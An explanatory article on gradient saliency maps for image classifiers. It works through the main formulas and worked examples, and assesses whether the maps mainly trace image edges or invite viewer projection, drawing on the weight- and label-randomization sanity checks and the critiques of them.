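# Do gradient saliency maps show what a neural network computes, or only image edges and the viewer's expectations?

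## What gradient saliency maps are, and two doubts about them

A gradient saliency map shows which pixels of an image matter to a neural network's output. To make one, a researcher computes how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixel by the size of that change. *Saliency Maps* (Sankaran, 2026) defines the result as a set of per-pixel importance scores that should explain a classifier's prediction for one image. These maps are also called heat maps, sensitivity maps and attribution maps. People use them hoping to learn why a network put a photograph in one category rather than another, and to catch networks that give right answers for bad reasons.

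One doubt about these maps is that they may mostly redraw the edges of the input image, which a simple filter can do without any network. Another is that people may see in them what they already expected to see, as they might with an ambiguous inkblot in a Rorschach test. The term "saliency map" covers at least seven formulas that behave differently, and a doubt that is sound for one can be wrong for another, so the formulas need explaining before the doubts can be assessed.

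### Class scores and derivatives

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns one number, the class score, for each category. The category with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities, but gradient maps usually start from the scores. This is because the probability of "dog" can go up when the other scores go down, even if its own score stays the same.

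Many layers lie between the pixels and the scores. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and training adjusts the weights. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small grids of weights across the whole image, and each grid produces a "feature map" that keeps the image's layout. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, usually follows the weighted sum. It computes ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

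Backpropagation is the standard way to compute derivatives in such a network. It starts at the class score and applies the chain rule backward, layer by layer. A saliency map uses the derivatives with respect to the pixels, rather than the weights as in training. At a ReLU, the backward signal passes unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive for that image, and becomes zero otherwise.

### The raw gradient

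Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the answer is obvious. If the class score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score. Writing $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, the raw gradient at pixel $i$ is

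$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A colour image has three gradient values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. One backward pass gives the whole map. They interpreted the map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object.

They tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses allowed per image, their boxes were wrong on 46.4% of the test images. The winning system, which unlike theirs had learned from more than image labels, was wrong on 29.9%. So the raw gradient carries some information about where an object is, but it is harder to say how much, because a segmentation program that used the photograph's own colours turned the scattered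 bright pixels into whole objects before the boxes were drawn.

### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

A derivative describes a tiny change. Someone who asks how much a pixel contributed to the score is asking about a larger one: what would happen if the pixel were not there at all? Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied the gradient by the pixel's own value,

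$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. They also found that multiplying made the maps look much better.

The estimate goes wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, and so is the derivative times the input, although the input is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence (often a black image), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, and averages the gradient along the way:

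$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, in general, the scores of all the pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes the method as a line integral divided into one share per pixel.

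Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, no ReLU, and weights w = (3, −1). Its output is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the image x = (2, 1) gives f(x) = 6 − 1 = 5.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The raw gradient is just the weights and would be the same for any image. Integrated Gradients comes to (x − x′) times w, because the slope is constant along the path. With a black baseline this equals gradient times input. With the baseline (1, 1), where f = 2, the scores add up to 5 − 2 = 3, and pixel 2 drops to zero only because it happens to have the same value as the baseline. (Anyone who checks this against Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, will find an extra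 factor of ½ in their formula for the linear case. It is a slip: with it the third row would add up to 2.5. Their argument does not depend on it.)

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as 0, a map that multiplies the gradient by the input is zero at every black pixel. It can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

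### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues proposed to add random noise to the image many times, compute a map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ can be any of the maps in this section, though it is usually the raw gradient. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. SmoothGrad has no effect on a linear classifier's map, since every copy has the same gradient. They had no ground truth, so they judged the results by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background.

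Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, let a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active and the signal is positive. With $f$ for the ReLU's output, $R_{\text{above}}$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ for a factor that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the rule is

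$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf 1[f > 0]\;\mathbf 1[R_{\text{above}} > 0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

Suppose two active ReLUs receive the backward signals 0.4 and −0.5. Ordinary backpropagation passes both on, while guided backpropagation replaces −0.5 with 0. This is meant to remove everything that counts against the neuron or class under study, and it produces strikingly clean images. But as Springenberg and colleagues note, the result is no longer a true gradient, so we can't infer from a pixel's brightness how much changing that pixel would change the score.

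Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of each feature map to get that map's weight, and add the feature maps up with those weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

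The last ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class's score. For VGG-16 and AlexNet, two widely used classifiers of the time, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which a program enlarges to cover the photograph, producing a soft blob. Bau remarks that the averaging step lacks the kind of theoretical justification that Integrated Gradients has; people use it because it works well in practice. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged blob, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to combine the blob's ability to distinguish classes with the fine detail of guided backpropagation. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation alone gave nearly identical maps for the two classes.

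These formulas produce numbers, often with signs, and someone has to choose how to show them as colours. Two people can honestly make rather different pictures from the same numbers. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background produce gradients of opposite sign. They also found that a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a map almost black unless their values are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile. The common rainbow overlay, from red for important to blue for unimportant, has other problems. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) lists colours that clash with the photograph and unimportant regions that still catch the eye, and some of its participants instead saw images with the unimportant regions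 blurred.

### Edge detectors, faithfulness and plausibility

An edge detector is a fixed filter that marks sharp changes of brightness. The classic Sobel filter slides a 3-by-3 grid of numbers over the image, multiplies each number by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds the products. The grid for vertical edges has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). On an evenly grey patch the sum is 0. On a patch that goes from black (0) on the left to white (1) on the right, it is 4. A second grid, rotated 90 degrees, detects horizontal edges. An edge detector involves no training and no classifier, so its output cannot explain a network's decision.

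A map can look like a good explanation without being one, so two properties need separate names. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network's output depends on. Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person. A Sobel filter applied to a photograph of a bird produces a crisp outline of the bird. That outline is a highly plausible explanation of the answer "bird", but it has no faithfulness because the filter doesn't use the network at all. The reverse happens with a linear classifier whose weights are random numbers. Its raw gradient map is those weights, which fully describe how the score depends on every pixel but look like static to a viewer.

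Faithfulness is hard to measure, and for some functions even the right answer is unclear. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x = (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, since raising x₂ further would do nothing. Another method, which averages over the possible orders of switching on the inputs, assigns ½ to each. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

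Selvaraju and colleagues tested saliency maps by covering patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recording how much the class score changed, and checking whether the maps were bright where the score changed most. The rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that their maps were more faithful than the existing ones. The figures support that conclusion, but they are all rather low, and covering a patch adds a shape to the photograph that may never have appeared in the network's training images.

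People's liking for a map doesn't show that it is informative. In the same work, 43 online workers saw maps made for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it was. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as more aesthetically pleasing, and 53.33% of the time with deconvolution, an older related method. If those two objects were the only possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time.

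### What the edge doubt claims

The edge doubt is that the visible structure in the map comes from the input image, and that the network's learned weights contribute little or nothing a viewer could make out.

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues stated a narrow version of the doubt about image edges. When a method multiplies the gradient by the image, a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. This applies to gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but not to the raw gradient. A year later, Adebayo and colleagues broadened the doubt. They compared the maps that several methods produced for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with the output of an edge detector for the same three photographs. They found some of the maps strikingly similar to that output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

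A saliency map that shows an object's outline may still be faithful, because the classifier may rely on that outline. But if a map only redraws the image, it should stay much the same when researchers replace the trained weights with random ones or train the network on shuffled labels. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed under random weights, while the raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps did. Guided Grad-CAM also has the highest correlation in the patch experiment, so the two tests give conflicting results for it. Summaries often omit the differences between methods. Bau, for example, describes "gradient-based methods" as producing nearly the same maps for scrambled and accurate networks, with Grad-CAM as the exception, although the raw gradient passed as well.

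### What the projection doubt claims

A saliency map shows bright and dark areas, and a viewer has to interpret them to conclude, for example, that the network recognised a bird by its beak. The projection doubt is that this conclusion comes largely from the viewer's own idea of how to recognise a bird.

*Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example. VGG-16 correctly labels a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl". The SmoothGrad map marks the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while the Grad-CAM map marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The chapter suggests that the network may have relied on the eggs and chopsticks together, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients. Each explanation fits its map, but the chapter concedes that nobody knows whether either is true. Expectation can also lead a viewer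 to reject a map. For a photograph of a dog beside a book, which the network labels "greyhound", Grad-CAM marks only the book, and the chapter dismisses the map as senseless. That may well be right, but it rests on what seems plausible, and a network that gave "greyhound" a probability of just 35% could have been responding to odd things.

Adebayo and colleagues raised this worry when discussing the edge detector, writing that "the human observer is at risk of confirmation bias" when reading highlighted edges as an explanation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) extended it to a whole style of research, which in their view relies on intuition and has in some cases produced only the illusion of progress. The 2021 study of blurred and rainbow maps has "belief projection" in its title. For *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), experimenters asked people to circle the image regions they thought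 important for a given label. They then used the averaged drawings, called "projected saliency maps", to model the expectations a viewer brings to a real saliency map.

An interpretation of a saliency map may be correct even if it matches what the viewer expects. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses and saw from its Grad-CAM maps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They counted the men and women in their training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the set, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. The count is good evidence for the bias, but the rise in accuracy is weaker evidence that the maps were right, since balanced training pictures would probably have helped even if no one had looked at a map.

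Either doubt can hold without the other. A Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells is too coarse to trace fine edges, yet a viewer can still use it to make up a story about the network's decision, as with the ramen. And a viewer who sees the same outline in a guided backpropagation map and a Sobel picture may read nothing into it. The two doubts therefore need different tests. To test for projection, researchers can keep the network and the photograph the same but show people a different map, such as one from another image or one made of random blobs. If people still explain the network's decision in the same words and with the same confidence, their explanation came from their own expectations rather than from the map.

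## Saliency maps before and after the network's weights are randomized

A direct way to test whether saliency maps show only image edges is to keep the photograph and change the network. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018, and later work on the question usually starts from their results. Their opening figure shows why looking at the maps isn't enough. It compares seven kinds of map from Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, using photographs of a junco (a small songbird), some corn and a wheaten terrier.

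The edge detector outlines the junco without using a network, so a saliency map's appearance can't establish that it is faithful to the network. The figure also doesn't prove that maps resembling the edge detector's output are independent of the network. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that neural networks process edges and shapes too, so some resemblance is unsurprising. Another reviewer found the resemblance only partial and thought the differences might come from the network. The paper's appendix adds numerical similarity scores, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a map's edges came directly from the photograph or through something the network had learned.

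### Replacing the weights

A network stores everything it learns in training in its weights and a few similar adjustable numbers, so two networks with the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, differ only in those numbers. The parameter randomization test compares a method's maps of the same photograph before and after a researcher replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. For a linear classifier, the raw gradient map equals the weights, so replacing weights of (3, −1) with (0.2, 0.9) changes the map from (3, −1) to (0.2, 0.9). A Sobel filter gives the same picture both times because it detects edges from the image alone.

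Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the layer nearest the output to the layer nearest the pixels, a procedure they call cascading randomization. They divided Inception v3 into 17 blocks: the layer that computes the class scores, then eleven "mixed" blocks that each apply filters of several sizes side by side, and finally five ordinary convolutional layers. At each stage they randomized one more block, left the blocks above it random, and recomputed all the maps. After the seventeenth stage, nothing the network had learned remained. They drew the random numbers from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

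The first stage randomizes only the top layer. The class scores become random mixtures of the features that the lower layers compute, so the network's answers are worthless, but the lower layers keep their trained weights. If a map doesn't change at this stage, it can't depend on how the network turns features into an answer.

A second version of the test randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. This shows which layers a map depends on. In a cascade, where each step adds to the layers already randomized, a map that changes late may be responding to the last block randomized or to the combined effect of all of them.

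The experiments also included two kinds of network much smaller than Inception v3, one with two convolutional layers and one with only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. Both kinds were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. On new MNIST digits, the convolutional network was right 99.2% of the time and the fully connected network 98.7%.

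### Measuring how much a map has changed

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 and compared maps in four ways. Two of these use Spearman rank correlation, which puts the pixels of each map in order of their scores and measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, the formula is

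$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" computes the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps once with signed scores and once with absolute values, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a map gives four pixels the scores (4, −3, 2, −1), and randomization flips the signs of the first and last, giving (−4, −3, 2, 1). The absolute values are the same in both maps, so their rank correlation is 1. The signed scores rank the pixels differently, and their correlation is −0.2. A picture that shows only absolute values would look the same for both maps, even though the first pixel has gone from the strongest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it.

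The third measure, the structural similarity index or SSIM, compares two images in small windows by their average brightness, their contrast and their pattern. For two windows $u$ and $v$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$, covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ and two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + c_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)}$$

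and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1. The last measure uses histograms of gradients, or HOGs. These record, for each square of 16 by 16 pixels, how strongly the brightness changes in each direction, and the measure is the ordinary correlation between the records of two maps. (The gradients in this name are changes of brightness across a picture, not derivatives of a network.) Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOGs only for ImageNet photographs, because these measures suit natural images.

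They compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and also compared pairs of random noise images, to find out how unrelated images would score. Almost every average score was within 0.005 of zero, and the highest was 0.078. A high score therefore means that two maps share something. But every comparison included a speckled image, so the results don't show how two unrelated smooth maps would score.

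### Guided backpropagation and the raw gradient

On every network and dataset Adebayo and colleagues tested, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same however many blocks they randomized. Randomizing single layers also left it almost unchanged. In their medical example, an Inception v4 network had learned to estimate a child's age from X-rays of the skeleton. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights, so a radiologist could not have used it to find out which bones the network had learned to use.

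Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed this result in *When Explanations Lie*. Using 200 images, they ran the cascade on VGG-16, on ResNet-50 (another ImageNet classifier) and on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. Guided backpropagation failed again, and so did six other methods, including deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the class score backward rather than derivatives. All seven change the rules of the backward pass. Among the methods they tested that change these rules, only DeepLIFT, which uses finite differences from a reference image, passed.

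Sixt and colleagues explained why several of the methods fail. These methods multiply the backward signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, which makes different signals increasingly alike. For example, if each layer applies the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) start at right angles but become (14, 13) and (13, 14) after three layers, which point in nearly the same direction. The final map, once scaled for display, therefore looks the same whatever signal the top layer sent down. The raw gradient uses the network's actual weights, which include negative values and can keep signals distinct. With rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), for example, the same two signals stay at right angles through any number of layers.

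This proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which also sets negative signals to zero. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed that method in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* and concluded that it partly reconstructs the input image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision.

The raw gradient map changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, and they count it as passing, though they set no numerical threshold. An earlier workshop paper by four of the six researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), claimed without exception that random networks give maps similar to those of trained ones. In that paper, the rank correlation for the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients fell at first, then held steady while they randomized the middle of Inception v3.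 In the later paper, they judged each method separately. The raw gradient clearly depends on the weights, but a "pass" doesn't show how strongly.

### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

With these two methods, a viewer can still make out the junco after Adebayo and colleagues have randomized several blocks, and the maps remain similar to the originals as measured by SSIM, HOGs and rank correlation with absolute values. The signed rank correlation, however, drops to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. The magnitudes keep the shape of the bird, but the signs, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, are no longer related to those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving shape to the multiplication by the image.

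On Inception v3, the signed curves for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient coincide, so all three methods do equally well by that measure. The raw gradient looks better only because its magnitudes change too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the cascade on an Inception network and also found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero after the first stage and stayed there. It concluded that all the methods it tested that leave the backward pass unaltered, including Integrated Gradients, are sensitive to the weights.

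How we judge these two methods should therefore depend on how someone uses the scores. A program that reads the signed scores would get very different input from the trained and random networks, but a person looking at a picture of the absolute values might not notice the difference. Scaling every map to the same range adds to this problem by hiding the sum of each map's scores. *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly's reply to the workshop paper, prints this sum beneath each Integrated Gradients map of an MNIST digit, where it approximates the difference in output between the image and a black baseline.

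### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM maps change under randomization, and they list Grad-CAM with the raw gradient as passing. But in their own SSIM results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM's scores stay among the highest throughout the cascade, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that fail.

The formula for SSIM may explain Grad-CAM's high score. An enlarged Grad-CAM grid hardly varies within a window of 5 by 5 pixels, so the variances and the covariance are close to zero, and the factor that compares patterns is close to $c_2/c_2 = 1$ whatever the two maps show. Only a difference in average brightness can still lower the score, and there is no such difference in regions where both maps are black. If this is right, Grad-CAM's high SSIM results mostly from its smoothness and isn't evidence that it ignores the weights.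 But SSIM then can't support the claim that Grad-CAM passes the test either. The paper's text supports that claim mainly with the visible change in the maps.

The result for Guided Grad-CAM is harder to accept. This map is the Grad-CAM blob multiplied by the guided backpropagation map. If randomization moves the blob away from the bird, the product should go dark over the bird, even though guided backpropagation hasn't changed. But Adebayo and colleagues report no change. A reviewer of their paper had noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. In one corner the Grad-CAM map was zero, so the product should have been zero too, but it wasn't. If the published maps came from the same code, the failure of Guided Grad-CAM is the failure of guided backpropagation counted twice. That would also explain why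 Guided Grad-CAM did so well when Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of photographs and so badly here.

### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test changes the training labels but keeps the training procedure the same. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained the same architecture until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of those pictures. Since the shape of a digit no longer predicts its label, a network can reach that accuracy only by memorising individual pictures. On new pictures, the trained network did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network that had learned the true labels. They ran the test on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, but not on Inception v3.

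Their reasoning is clearest in a medical example. Suppose someone randomly assigns diagnoses to CT scans, trains a network on them and gets the same saliency maps as with the correct diagnoses. Those maps can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients changed mainly in their signs. The digit remained easy to see in these maps, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, but they also saw it on Fashion MNIST.

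Guided backpropagation did somewhat better when the network was trained on shuffled labels than in the other test, since its maps changed visibly. But it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, and a viewer could easily accept those scores as the reason for the answer "0".

Shuffling the labels gives weaker evidence than randomizing the weights. A network that memorizes pictures has still learned something from them. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper objected that the features that help classify an image may also help memorize it, in which case a faithful map could change little after the labels were shuffled. The reviewer still expected some difference, and thought the revised paper still lacked a thorough discussion of the point.

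### The argument from invariance

Guided backpropagation produces the same map for a given photograph whether the network is trained or has random weights, even though the trained network usually classifies the object correctly and the random one does no better than chance. An explanation of the trained network's answer has to depend at least partly on what the network learned, so the map can't be such an explanation.

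If a method produces the same map for the trained network and the randomized one, someone shown that map can only guess which network it came from. They also can't use it to find out what is wrong with the trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues use "invariance" to mean any change to the model or the data that doesn't alter a method's output. Every method has invariances, and many are harmless. For instance, adding 5 to a class score for all images doesn't change its raw gradient, and nobody would expect it to change a map of important pixels. An invariance rules out a method only when it conflicts with the user's purpose. A method that is insensitive to the weights is unsuitable for debugging a network, because the fault is usually in what the network has learned. This reasoning also applies beyond classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies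 both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

The trained and randomized networks clearly compute different functions, but whether their maps are the same depends on how similarity is measured, as the signed and unsigned correlations for Integrated Gradients illustrate. The comparison also covers only the finished maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a way to measure the distance between two entire backward passes, layer by layer, and finds that this distance separates trained from randomized networks even where the maps look alike. The backward pass may therefore contain information about the weights that is missing from the finished map, which is all a viewer sees.

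The test's most debatable assumption is that the maps should differ. A convolutional network with random weights still responds to its input, and it may respond most strongly to the outline of the junco, just as the trained network does. Whether the two networks depend on different pixels varies with the task and the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passes the test on images built so that only one of several objects determines the label. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanging map may reveal something about the architecture, since random networks can do useful work such as removing noise from an image. They would use such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

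### Why passing doesn't make a map faithful

A saliency method can pass the parameter randomization test without explaining anything about the network. Suppose a program adds up all the network's weights, uses the total to seed a random number generator, and colours the pixels with the resulting numbers. Randomizing the weights would almost certainly change the total, and so produce a completely different picture. The method would pass the test, with scores near zero on every measure of similarity between the two pictures.

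Subject to the doubts above, a map used for debugging needs to pass these tests, but passing isn't enough. One reviewer wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones, and Adebayo and colleagues call them sanity checks for the same reason. Researchers sometimes forget this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, finds that the maps change a good deal when its weights are randomized, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The result does show that the maps depend on the weights, which rules out one serious fault, but maps that highlighted the wrong regions could have changed just as much.

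### Why the result doesn't make every gradient map an edge detector

An edge detector doesn't use the network's weights, so it would score 1 on every measure at every stage of the cascade. Guided backpropagation comes close to that, but the raw gradient doesn't, because randomization changes both its signs and its magnitudes. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, randomization preserves the outline of the object but scrambles the signs, which an edge detector would also preserve.

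Even for guided backpropagation, insensitivity to the weights doesn't by itself show that the map consists of edges, because a blurred copy of the photograph would fail the test too. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the failing methods to unsupervised image processing in general, giving edge detection, segmentation and noise removal as examples. Their evidence for edges in particular is the visual likeness in their opening figure, a derivation for a network with a single convolutional layer, and one further experiment. They blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, fed the result to the network, and compared the new maps with those for the whole photograph. In the main text they conclude that "saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image", but in the appendix caption they claim a visual resemblance only for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

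## Whether the randomization test is a fair test

In the parameter randomization test, a method is judged to ignore the network's weights if its maps look similar before and after the weights are randomized. But two maps can also look alike because of the photograph, the way they are displayed or the measure of similarity, and they can look different because both are noisy. Critics of the 2018 results have found examples of each.

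### Black pixels and the multiplied image

In their 2018 workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits as they randomized a small convolutional network. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and later maps stayed close to 1. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, attributed this to the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always score zero when the baseline is black.

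Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black. One network's map gives the other two pixels the scores 1 and 2, and a second network's map gives them 2 and 1. Tied pixels share their average rank, so the eight zeros all get rank 4.5, and the other two pixels get ranks 9 and 10 in opposite orders. The correlation of the ranks is 0.98 over all ten pixels and −1 over the two that aren't black. More generally, if a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation of two large maps is about

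$$\rho \approx \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 for $z = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $z = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly simulated the effect with random lists of 784 numbers, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, and got values above 0.8 when the lists had zeros in the same half of their positions.

They then left out the black pixels. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized and levelled off at about 0.4. It didn't reach zero because both maps still contain the same digit as a factor. When they multiplied the same digit by different random numbers, the products had an average correlation of 0.424, so the maps of the trained and randomized networks were about as similar as two random maps of the same digit. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero even when the black pixels were included.

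They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In these pictures, parts of a handwritten 8 flip from positive to negative as the network becomes random, and the trained network's map covers whole strokes while the random networks' maps look disjointed. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, not that they had shown it to be trustworthy. They also conceded that people look at the pictures, not the numbers.

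Adebayo and colleagues accepted part of the criticism, and their later paper reports signed correlations beside the unsigned ones. Multiplication by the image can explain why a viewer can still make out the junco in the ImageNet maps, but black pixels can't, since a photograph rarely has many pixels that are exactly black. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the effect of this multiplication by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. On an Inception network, the structural similarity between the original and randomized maps was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third stage of the cascade onward.

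The factor contains no weights, so the bird's shape in a randomized map gives no information about the network. Without the factor, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the cascade on BERT, a language model, after training it to label sentences as positive or negative. The maps before and after randomization had a typical similarity near zero, with or without the factor. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the scores in each list to get one score per word, so positive and negative scores could cancel. The lists also have no outline for a reader to recognise. The apparent fault in Integrated Gradients therefore comes largely from showing its magnitudes as a picture.

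### One object on an empty background

A map may also stay the same because both networks really do depend on the same pixels. For example, a linear classifier for images of four pixels in a row might have the trained weights (3, 2, 0, 0), so it uses only the left half of the image. A randomized copy might have the weights (2, 3, −3, 2). Gradient times input is exactly right for a linear classifier because it gives the amount each pixel adds to the score.

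| Image | Map, trained weights | Map, random weights | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object on the left: (1, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0) | 0.85 |
| An object on each side: (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, −3, 2) | −0.19 |

The method appears to fail the test on the first image, although both maps are correct. The left object is the only thing in that image, so any classifier that responds at all must respond to it. The same method passes when the image contains a second object.

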